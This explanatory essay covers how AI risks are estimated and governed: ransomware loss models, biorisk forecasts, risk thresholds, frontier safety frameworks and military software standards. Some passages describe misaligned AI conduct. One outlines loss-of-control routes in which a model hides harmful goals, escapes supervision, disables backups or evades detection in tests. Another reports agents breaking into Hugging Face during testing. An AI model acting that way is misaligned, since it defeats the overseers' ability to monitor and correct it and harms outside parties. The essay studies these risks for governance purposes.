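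They first split the yearly damage into the number of criminal groups, the attacks per group, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success. They estimate the chance of success by going through the steps of an attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics. For example, they give the attackers a 65 percent chance of moving from the first computer to the rest of the network, and then an 80 percent chance of encrypting the files. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives a 6.4 percent chance that an attack succeeds.

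Next they estimate the damage in a world where criminals get no significant help from AI, using industry surveys, police information and past cases:

10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

They check this estimate against other evidence. It implies that a group takes in about $210,000 a year per member before costs, which they consider plausible. Extended to all ransomware groups, it implies total ransoms of about $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024.

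Estimating what AI adds is harder. The researchers picked two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a given task. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again.

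This took so much of the experts' time that the researchers did it for only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware one. For the other eight, they used a language model to simulate five different cybersecurity experts. They also ran the model on the ransomware scenario for comparison.

Finally, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The output is a range of possible yearly losses. These are some of the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware, assuming that criminals have unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025:

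| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 18% | 66% | 93% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 12% | 34% | 63% |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million |

If we keep every other factor at its value without AI, changing the number of groups (the first row) from its low figure to its high one raises the estimated yearly loss from about $38 million to about $590 million.

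The human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups mostly agreed about the probabilities of individual steps, with the simulated answers within 6 percent of the human ones on average. They disagreed about quantities that have no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think comparisons are more useful, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most. Comparisons also need care, because in two of the nine scenarios the estimated damage went down when criminals had AI. One reason given in the simulated experts' answers was that AI tools could slow down some attackers. But the answers also had narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so part of the decrease came from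 the way the model answered the questions.

### Forecasting an engineered epidemic

This method suits ransomware because ransomware attacks happen every week. Mass-casualty biological attacks are much rarer, so forecasts of them rely more on judgment.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if large language models (LLMs) reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

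We can't determine from the historical record which of these numbers is closer to the truth. Even 50 years without such an epidemic would give a 95 percent upper bound on the annual probability of 3 ÷ 50, or 6 percent. Lowering the bound to 1.5 percent would take 200 years without one, and the technology would not stay the same for that long.

But researchers can test parts of the forecast. In 2025, the group Active Site ran a randomized trial on whether access to language models helped people with laboratory work, and forecasters predicted the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability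 of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their forecasts moved closer together.

The trial tested only one of the steps that could lead to an outbreak. The forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from using a language model, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. A trial cannot test whether that estimate of the likelihood is right.

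### Why loss of control is harder

No criminal record or laboratory trial covers the whole path to loss of control. In an essay published by MIRI, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor notes that engineers have no earlier superintelligent machines to learn from. He thinks extinction is extremely likely if someone builds one. The 5 to 10 percent he cites from a 2023 survey is a range only because the median answer changed with the wording of the question.

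An analyst could still list the steps. Perhaps a model would have to acquire a harmful goal, hide it, escape supervision, gain resources and defeat attempts to stop it. If each step has a 50 percent chance given the ones before, the total is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03, or 3 percent.

But this estimate covers only one route. If there are ten independent routes with the same probability, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 27 percent. Someone who thinks one of the five steps is nearly impossible will get almost zero. Data can't settle which answer is right, because each rests on different assumptions about what the possible routes are. With the ransomware model, by contrast, everyone roughly agrees on how an attack works and argues about the numbers.

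The system may also find a route that the analyst left out. Wisakanto and colleagues write that, for a traditional risk assessor, modeling modern AI is like modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Murray and colleagues want their method to cover loss of control eventually, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. In their cyberattack paper, they acknowledge that entirely novel threats would require a different approach.

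Possible mistakes in the argument are a particular problem for anyone who claims that the risk is tiny, because under Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula the risk they add can exceed the calculated figure. Suppose a company calculates a one-in-a-million chance of losing control of its model. If there is a 1 percent chance that its argument is badly wrong and the risk is really 5 percent, the total rises to about 1 in 2,000. Critics can therefore challenge the one-in-a-million figure just by showing that the company might have overlooked something, whereas they would have to dispute the reasons behind an estimate of 5 percent, even though it could also be far too high or too low.

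### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

An estimate can settle a decision only if there is a limit to compare it with. That limit is a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. A capability threshold instead triggers safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, whatever the resulting risk.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discussed risk thresholds for frontier AI in 2024, and Murray and colleagues hope regulators will compare such thresholds with estimates from methods like theirs. They point to aviation, where one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours equals one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting limits for cyberattacks using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update with new evidence. The ransomware model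 is also a Bayesian network.

Existing limits on acceptable risk vary widely. The MIRI essay estimates very roughly that well-run US oil and gas companies routinely accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the danger and choose to fly. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton decided before the calculations were done that he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million.

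*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), by two researchers at the AI Now Institute, argues that AI companies should not set these limits themselves. It bases this argument on the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found risk analysis. Starr recommended that nuclear power cause at most about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, which he considered equivalent to the risks people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept.

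Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of doing both jobs and of "safety revisionism", their term for replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones under the same names. For example, a company may promise that its model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe without defining a catastrophe or saying how small the chance must be. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI in weapons and critical infrastructure to meet the kind of thresholds that already apply to nuclear and defense systems. One of their examples is the highest safety integrity level, at which a protective function may fail no more than 1 in 10,000 times it is needed.

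They do not want anyone to estimate the chance of human extinction, and describe existential risk from AI as speculative. They think an assessment has to address a specific use in a specific setting, because a general assessment of a general-purpose model would be intractable.

The proposal is workable for a narrow use. If a neural network has to shut down a machine in an emergency, testers could simulate 30,000 realistic emergencies and check whether it meets the limit. The proposal works less well for a model that millions of people use for different purposes, because a criminal who uses it for ransomware will not submit that use for approval. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that new technologies have always been open to misuse and that misuse is not a safety hazard in the engineering sense. They may be right about the terminology, but a government worried about the harm still needs some way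 to limit it.

Their point about who should decide is stronger, because it applies even where nobody can produce a good estimate. Suppose a legislature adopted Compton's limit for loss of control. No developer could show that its model met the limit, so the regulator would have to ban the model, waive the limit or accept some other kind of evidence. Each option is a political choice, and it would be better for elected officials to make it openly than for a company to make it by releasing the model.

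### Are uncertain estimates worth having?

The obvious objection to these estimates is that experts disagree too much. Ziosi and colleagues find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI in general, which they attribute to the speed of change. When estimates range from negligible to near certain, a regulator can find an expert to support almost any decision.

People who favor estimates answer that experts disagree with or without numbers, and that numbers make it clear where. Two experts can both call a risk "significant" and mean very different things. If one expects 12 ransomware groups and the other 58, they know what to argue about. The forecasts about epidemics show that evidence can then bring people closer together, although the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial results, so some may have just moved toward the group.

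Disagreement also matters less when every plausible estimate is on the same side of the limit. The low end of the survey result, 5 percent, is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. Even if the surveyed experts exaggerated the risk a thousandfold, it would still exceed his limit. This argument won't persuade people who consider the scenario far-fetched. Compton also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to do the calculation.

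A more serious objection is that the estimates depend on assumptions that nobody can test. The ransomware model assumes that attackers can get around all safeguards, and it leaves out most of what defenders might do in response. Murray and colleagues also concede that no objective data links benchmark scores to the factors in their model. The experts' main task is to supply that link, which determines how much of the damage we attribute to AI.

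Supporters of estimates reply that every decision about an AI model depends on assumptions, and in a risk model like this one they are at least written down. Anyone who thinks safeguards stop half of the attackers can enter that figure and recalculate. A company that releases an AI model without an estimate is also assuming the risk is acceptable, but outsiders can't see why. With ransomware, researchers can eventually correct bad assumptions. If the risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay flat, they know something is wrong. With an event that could happen only once, they would learn this too late.

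A single figure such as $102 million a year also gives false precision, because it looks exact and readers tend to forget the range around it. The choice between the median and the average can change the conclusion. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware with AI, the average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a few very bad outcomes pulled it up. A company could honestly report the median while its critics reported the average, and only one of the two figures might be above the limit.

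Bands and ranges help with this, and a regulator could go further by requiring the high end of the range to be below the limit. Developers would then have a reason to collect better evidence, which would narrow the range, but also to hire confident experts. In the ransomware study, the researchers checked whether experts whose guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they recognized that they might be wrong. Some did, and others hardly did. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human ones did, which would make them attractive to a company that wanted a narrow range.

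Estimates of misuse are still worth making despite these objections, because data limits some of the guesses and events can expose mistakes. The objections are much harder to answer for loss of control. An estimate of that risk can show what its author believes and may be a good reason to be careful, but we can't use it to certify that a model is safe enough.

### Which AI hazards resemble military software?

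The software rule in MIL-STD-882E is meant for cases where only the probability of failure is missing. Some AI hazards fit that description much better than others:

| Hazard | What people can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A model misreads X-rays | How often it is wrong on a large set of X-rays | Whether future patients will be similar |
| A model controls a truck's brakes | How it performs in simulated and real driving | How often it will fail in rare situations |
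| Criminals use a model for ransomware | Past losses and the model's hacking skills | How the model changes the number and success of attacks |
| People lose control of a model | How it behaves in staged tests | Whether and how this could happen at all |

The X-ray model is more like the nuclear plant valve than like military software. Its mistakes come from its design and training rather than wear, but they are common enough to count, and a hospital can keep counting them after it starts using the model. There is little reason to give up a measured error rate as long as the patients and the model stay the same.

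The truck is the closest match. Engineers can trace how a braking failure would lead to a crash, grade the severity and see which backups remain. They lack only a defensible figure for how often the model will fail in situations the tests didn't include, and MIL-STD-882E was written for that problem.

Misuse fits less well. The military's control categories assume that the operator can help prevent a mishap, but in a ransomware attack the operator wants to cause the harm. The model may do exactly what the operator asks, so there may be no failure to count.

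Two probabilities are unknown for loss of control. The first, as with the truck's software, is the chance of a failure, and the second is the chance that a failure leads to a mishap. For the truck, engineers can learn a lot about the second by examining the backups, because the braking software will not try to disable the emergency brake. A model capable enough to escape human control might try to disable its backups, so its developers can't assume the backups are independent. They can run the model ten million times and measure its everyday mistakes very precisely, and still have no record of the failure that worries them most.

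## What do frontier AI rules ask developers to show now?

Frontier AI rules mostly ask a developer to show what its model can do and which safeguards protect it. Some also ask how likely serious harm is, but developers tend to answer by describing the model's abilities. A few of the newest rules come closer to MIL-STD-882E because they call for stronger evidence as models become more dangerous. Even under those rules, developers largely decide how much analysis and testing is enough.

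### Company promises with legal force

Most of these rules began as company policies. Anthropic introduced the first in September 2023, and 11 companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. These policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, describe which catastrophic risks a company looks for, what would make it add safeguards, and who decides whether to go ahead.

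Legislators then built on the frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers of models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois lawmakers included an audit requirement in SB 315.

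When a law enforces a company's own promises, vague promises are safer for the company than precise ones. A developer that promises 3,000 hours of testing and stops after 2,900 has plainly broken its promise, but a failure to test "as appropriate" is much harder to prove.

An audit doesn't solve this problem if the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to an outside review about once a year, in which the reviewer checks whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments but does not judge the outcome.

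The frameworks also cover only very large harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. By comparison, the Pentagon's top severity category starts at one death or $10 million. Anthropic's framework gives no figure but covers harms such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilization of global systems. A company can therefore comply with its framework and still release a model that contributes to a fatal accident.

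### Capabilities in place of probabilities

OpenAI says in its governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from three sources: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This sounds like the military's matrix for hardware. But OpenAI makes these estimates "where appropriate and practicable" by placing models in tiers, and the tiers describe abilities. These are the tiers for cyberattacks:

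| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives as much help as public sources, or material technical help with known methods of attack |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |

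Each tier starts at a capability threshold. Developers use such thresholds as a proxy for risk because many of the feared harms require a particular ability, and testers can check for that ability before anyone gets hurt, without forecasting how many criminals will want to use it.

The substitute is incomplete, though. Of the three factors in the previous section's formula, a threshold covers only whether the capability exists, not the chances of misuse and of resulting harm. Imagine two models that could both help a novice make a known virus. One is open to everybody, with a 1 percent chance of a serious attempt at misuse each year. The other is available only to vetted laboratories, where the chance is 0.01 percent. If 1 attempt in 10 succeeds, the yearly risks are

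1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, and

1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Both models are in the same tier, but one is 100 times as dangerous. Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards meant to reduce the other two factors, so a company also needs evidence that the safeguards work.

Other frameworks follow the same pattern. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), published on the website of the AI evaluation group METR, defines tiers by capability and assigns safeguards to each. It covers the same risks as OpenAI's framework, including harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI has no settled way to assess manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

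Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has alert thresholds, which are test results that warn that a model may be close to a dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company plans. The passage doesn't specify how much evidence these bodies need to see before approving the plan.

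Thresholds can also be hard to define. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a doubled pace would raise it to 9 × 9 = 81.

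Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, AI that greatly speeds up research doesn't cross the threshold if other obstacles slow research down by as much. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". MIL-STD-882E's severity categories are crude, but an engineer can at least tell whether an injury would make someone miss a day of work.

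### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Test results are often ambiguous, and OpenAI's policy is to err on the side of caution. The company reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats the result of a single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools.

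This caution is justified because a dangerous ability is hard to rule out by testing. If a model attacks a well-defended network 30 times and fails every time, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is 3 ÷ 30, or 10 percent. At that rate, an attacker who let the model try 50 times would get in at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995, or 99.5 percent.

To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts.

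The default puts the burden of proof on the developer. It is like the Pentagon's rule for missing work, which requires a program to record a risk even if nobody has found a defect. One weakness is that "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI describes its decision as a holistic judgment based on all the evidence, so one reviewer could be satisfied after 30 failed attacks while another might want 3,000.

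The most important use of the default so far was for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The decision fell under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework requires safeguards before release for models at its High level, and also during development for models at its Critical level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, also links the company's new safeguards to its models' growing cyber capabilities. Constantin (2026), in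 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), 25 days after it had begun the stricter controls. If it had waited for confirmation, its staff would have spent those 25 days working with Astra, a Critical model, under weaker controls.

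Despite the rating, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organizations two days later, in a version that refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can't decide that from a finding of "cannot rule out." OpenAI made this decision about Astra itself, whereas in the military a government official has to accept the remaining risk.

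Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently. Its earlier policy required an affirmative case about misalignment (the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own) once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without declaring the threshold crossed. This was sensible because readers get the argument even if they disagree about the model's abilities.

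Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report from September 2026, also rates misalignment qualitatively. The Astra question was easier to settle because a model that breaks into a well-defended system has demonstrated the ability to do so. Misalignment is harder to assess because it concerns what a model would choose to do, and a model may behave well in a test because it has recognized the test. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control includes the ability to evade detection reliably across many kinds of evaluation, and a model with that ability could hide it during testing. If OpenAI applied its default strictly, good test results alone could never keep a very capable model out of that tier.

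### From lists of controls to strong arguments

Anthropic used to specify its safeguards in advance. Earlier editions of its policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. The company still uses the levels to describe its current protections, but it now considers such lists too rigid for future models. For those, it describes what a developer should be able to argue:

| Threshold | What the developer should argue |
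|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| The model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-funded teams will not become significantly more likely to do so either |
| People rely heavily on a model that could plausibly commit serious sabotage | The model will not commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
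| The model automates the work of top research teams | Not even states or the company's own insiders will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the model itself is unlikely to cause one |

Britain's Ministry of Defence made the same change in 2004, and its project teams soon missed the old guidance. Anthropic foresees a similar difficulty because companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments, preferably under national regulation.

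Anthropic also wants stronger evidence as the danger grows, which is the closest any of these rules comes to the military's levels of rigor. While sabotage is merely plausible, a fairly simple argument that the model is not capable enough to carry it out may be enough. As sabotage becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need some combination of code review, monitoring, tests of the model's abilities and evidence that it does not tend to deceive. Once models automate research, they may have produced much of the safety evidence themselves. Anthropic then expects "very high evidentiary standards", including a careful analysis of whether a model has manipulated the evidence.

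But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. If it is clearly in the lead, it promises to delay its most capable models until it has a strong argument. If all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments, it promises to at least match their safety. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

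GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. One of the new policy's lead developers wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both sides have a point, but the new promise is weakest in a close race, when a company has the most reason to skimp on safety.

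The firmest new requirement is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In it, the company must describe its models' abilities and safeguards, assess the remaining risk from each kind of threat, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. When Anthropic introduced these reports in February, it said they would quantify risk, but the policy does not require a number. Anthropic could therefore comply by calling a risk "low" and explaining why.

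The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report if its case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can raise concerns.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that automates AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. These are good rules for choosing a reviewer, but until a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic can publish a heavily redacted report without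 review unless the trust asks for one. Such a report would lack an independent reader, the obvious protection against the kind of assumption that undermined the Nimrod safety case.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases before training continues

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was still testing the model behind the agents, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

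On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

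The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the practices that OpenAI thinks such a case should include:

- People and AI agents check the training tasks so that training does not reward a model for cheating.
- Developers track how often the model recognizes that it is being tested, and set limits that block further progress.
- Attackers, including earlier versions of the model in training, try to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs.
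- A monitor watches the agents live, alerts a person on call, and can pause a run automatically.
- Investigators can rely on records of the agents' actions that nobody is able to alter.

The list is fairly specific about the kinds of evidence but not about the amount. For example, OpenAI wants the monitor to have high recall, meaning that it should catch most of the misaligned actions. A monitor that catches 90 percent of them misses ten times as many as one that catches 99 percent, and someone could call either figure high. Unlike the military, OpenAI does not tie the amount of evidence to the severity of a failure. It calls the list initial guidelines and says it is working on a framework to codify them.

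The guidelines also cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety case normally supports a decision to deploy a system. A safety case that covers only the training sandbox would not show that customers can use the model safely.

OpenAI closed part of this gap in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandbox. It had also held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards would take more time. Senior safety bodies "may" review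 the company's decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often they do.

At the end of the month, OpenAI proposed rules for the whole industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and OpenAI suggested perplexity as one of the common measures.

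Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Regulators could compare companies on this measure much more easily than on a holistic judgment, if all the models are tested on the same text. But perplexity is a poor measure of any particular danger. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they attack networks, depending on their later training.

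Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI listed no revised version among its safety posts from 7 October to 9 November.

### How the frameworks score

SaferAI, which produced the ransomware estimates in the previous section, did the most detailed published grading of these frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons and quotations for each of the 780 scores.

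Anthropic did best with 34 percent and the Canadian company Cohere worst with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
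| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| All areas | 18% | 54% |

The last column helps show where companies may be ignoring known solutions and where solutions may not exist yet. A company could score well on governance by imitating its competitors, yet the median company has no dedicated executive risk officer and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits. In risk analysis, combining all the companies' best practices would still yield a score of only 39 percent. The researchers suggest that the methods for this may still be under development.

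Companies are particularly weak at setting quantitative limits. Stelling and colleagues want each company to state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and to pair measurable warning signs with measurable safeguards. For example, a company might commit to having safeguards that stop 99.9 percent of test attacks if a model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and explain why this keeps the risk below the limit. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining the risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

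In this scheme, assurance is part of treating risks. It means positive evidence of safety for cases where security and safeguards against misuse are not enough. A safety case is one form of assurance. For loss of control, the researchers found that companies mostly describe open research questions instead of measures they will take.

The researchers graded whether a commitment exists, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The criteria follow a framework by Campos, who is also one of the graders, and others, so companies lose points for disagreeing with SaferAI about how to manage risk. A company that doubts anyone can defend a probability for loss of control will score badly on risk tolerance, even if its doubt is reasonable. The grades also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework.

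The findings still support the complaint that frameworks can inspire more confidence than they deserve. Words like "threshold" and "acceptable risk" remind readers of aviation, where a regulator sets a tolerated failure rate and checks the manufacturer's evidence. Most AI frameworks have neither a regulator's limit nor a regulator's check. Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. Stelling and colleagues think the frameworks are more useful for improving a company's own practice than for holding it to account.

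### How close this comes to the military rule

The demands on developers are a mixture of all three types of evidence:

| What the developer has to show | Where the demand comes from | Type of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and probability of harm, by tier | OpenAI's governance framework | A probability in name, a capability threshold in practice |
| Whether a model has reached High or Critical | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability threshold |
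| A response plan after an alert | Google DeepMind's framework | Capability threshold |
| The risk that remains after safeguards | Anthropic's Risk Reports | A judgment of risk, with no number required |
| A strong argument that a catastrophe will not become significantly more likely | Anthropic's recommendations to the industry | Depth of evidence, triggered by a capability threshold |
| Safety documentation before training continues | OpenAI's September guidelines | Depth of evidence, with the amount left open |
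| A framework that meets set criteria | EU code of practice | Mostly capability thresholds, judging by OpenAI's framework |
| A published framework that the company follows | California's SB 53 | Whatever the company has promised |

Like the Pentagon, the companies can act without a defensible estimate of the probability of failure, and they treat missing knowledge as a reason for caution. The main difference is that a high grade in MIL-STD-882E triggers more analysis and testing, while capability thresholds mostly trigger more protection, such as filters, access controls and better security for a model's weights. Protection can reduce risk a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the model itself is sound.

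The AI rules also don't set a minimum for what developers must do. A military contractor must complete a fixed set of tasks for each SwCI, however confident it is that the software works, whereas an AI developer that must make a "strong argument" can choose what to include. This freedom is useful while the science is changing quickly, but makes it hard to show that an argument is incomplete.

A model's capability tier also stays the same wherever the model runs, whereas the military's control categories depend on what surrounds the software. OpenAI's November process partly corrects for this because reviewers consider a model's access as well as its capabilities, but the company has not published a scale showing how much evidence each level of access requires.

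Finally, an AI developer faces weaker consequences for skipping the work. The Pentagon requires missing work to be rated as a risk that someone with authority has to accept, and no AI rule does the same. A regulator could adopt that rule now, but the list of required analyses would be harder to adopt because the most demanding ones assume that engineers can read the program.

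## Can the required analysis and testing be done on a neural network?

Only some of the required analysis and testing can be done on a neural network. Engineers can analyze the requirements and architecture of the system around the network much as they would for other software, and they can test the network itself. But they can't analyze the network's design or code in the usual sense, because its behavior comes from numerical weights that nobody chose. MIL-STD-882E requires design and code analysis only for software at the most critical levels of its software criticality index (SwCI).

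### What training leaves for a reviewer

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies simple functions to them, usually in many layers. Training starts with more or less random weights. A program shows the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, and further training then rewards the kinds of answers its developers prefer.

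The truck's braking rule shows what this does to code analysis. A moving truck should brake if the driver presses the pedal or a sensor detects an obstacle. Suppose a tiny network makes the decision. Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the truck brakes if

0.6 × pedal + 0.6 × obstacle > 0.5.

Either input alone gives 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the truck brakes. If training had produced a threshold of 1.0 instead, the truck would brake only when both inputs were active at once. This is the same mistake as typing "and" where "or" belongs in ordinary code, where a reviewer could see the wrong word. In the network, the code is the same in both cases and only a number differs.

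The coverage tests don't help either. The program contains a single comparison, so even the strictest coverage requirement in the military guide needs only one test where the comparison is true and one where it is false. Both networks brake when the pedal is pressed and an obstacle is ahead, and both do nothing when the pedal isn't pressed and there is no obstacle, so the faulty network passes both tests with full coverage.

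An engineer can check three numbers by hand. A large language model has billions, and each output depends on a great many of them.

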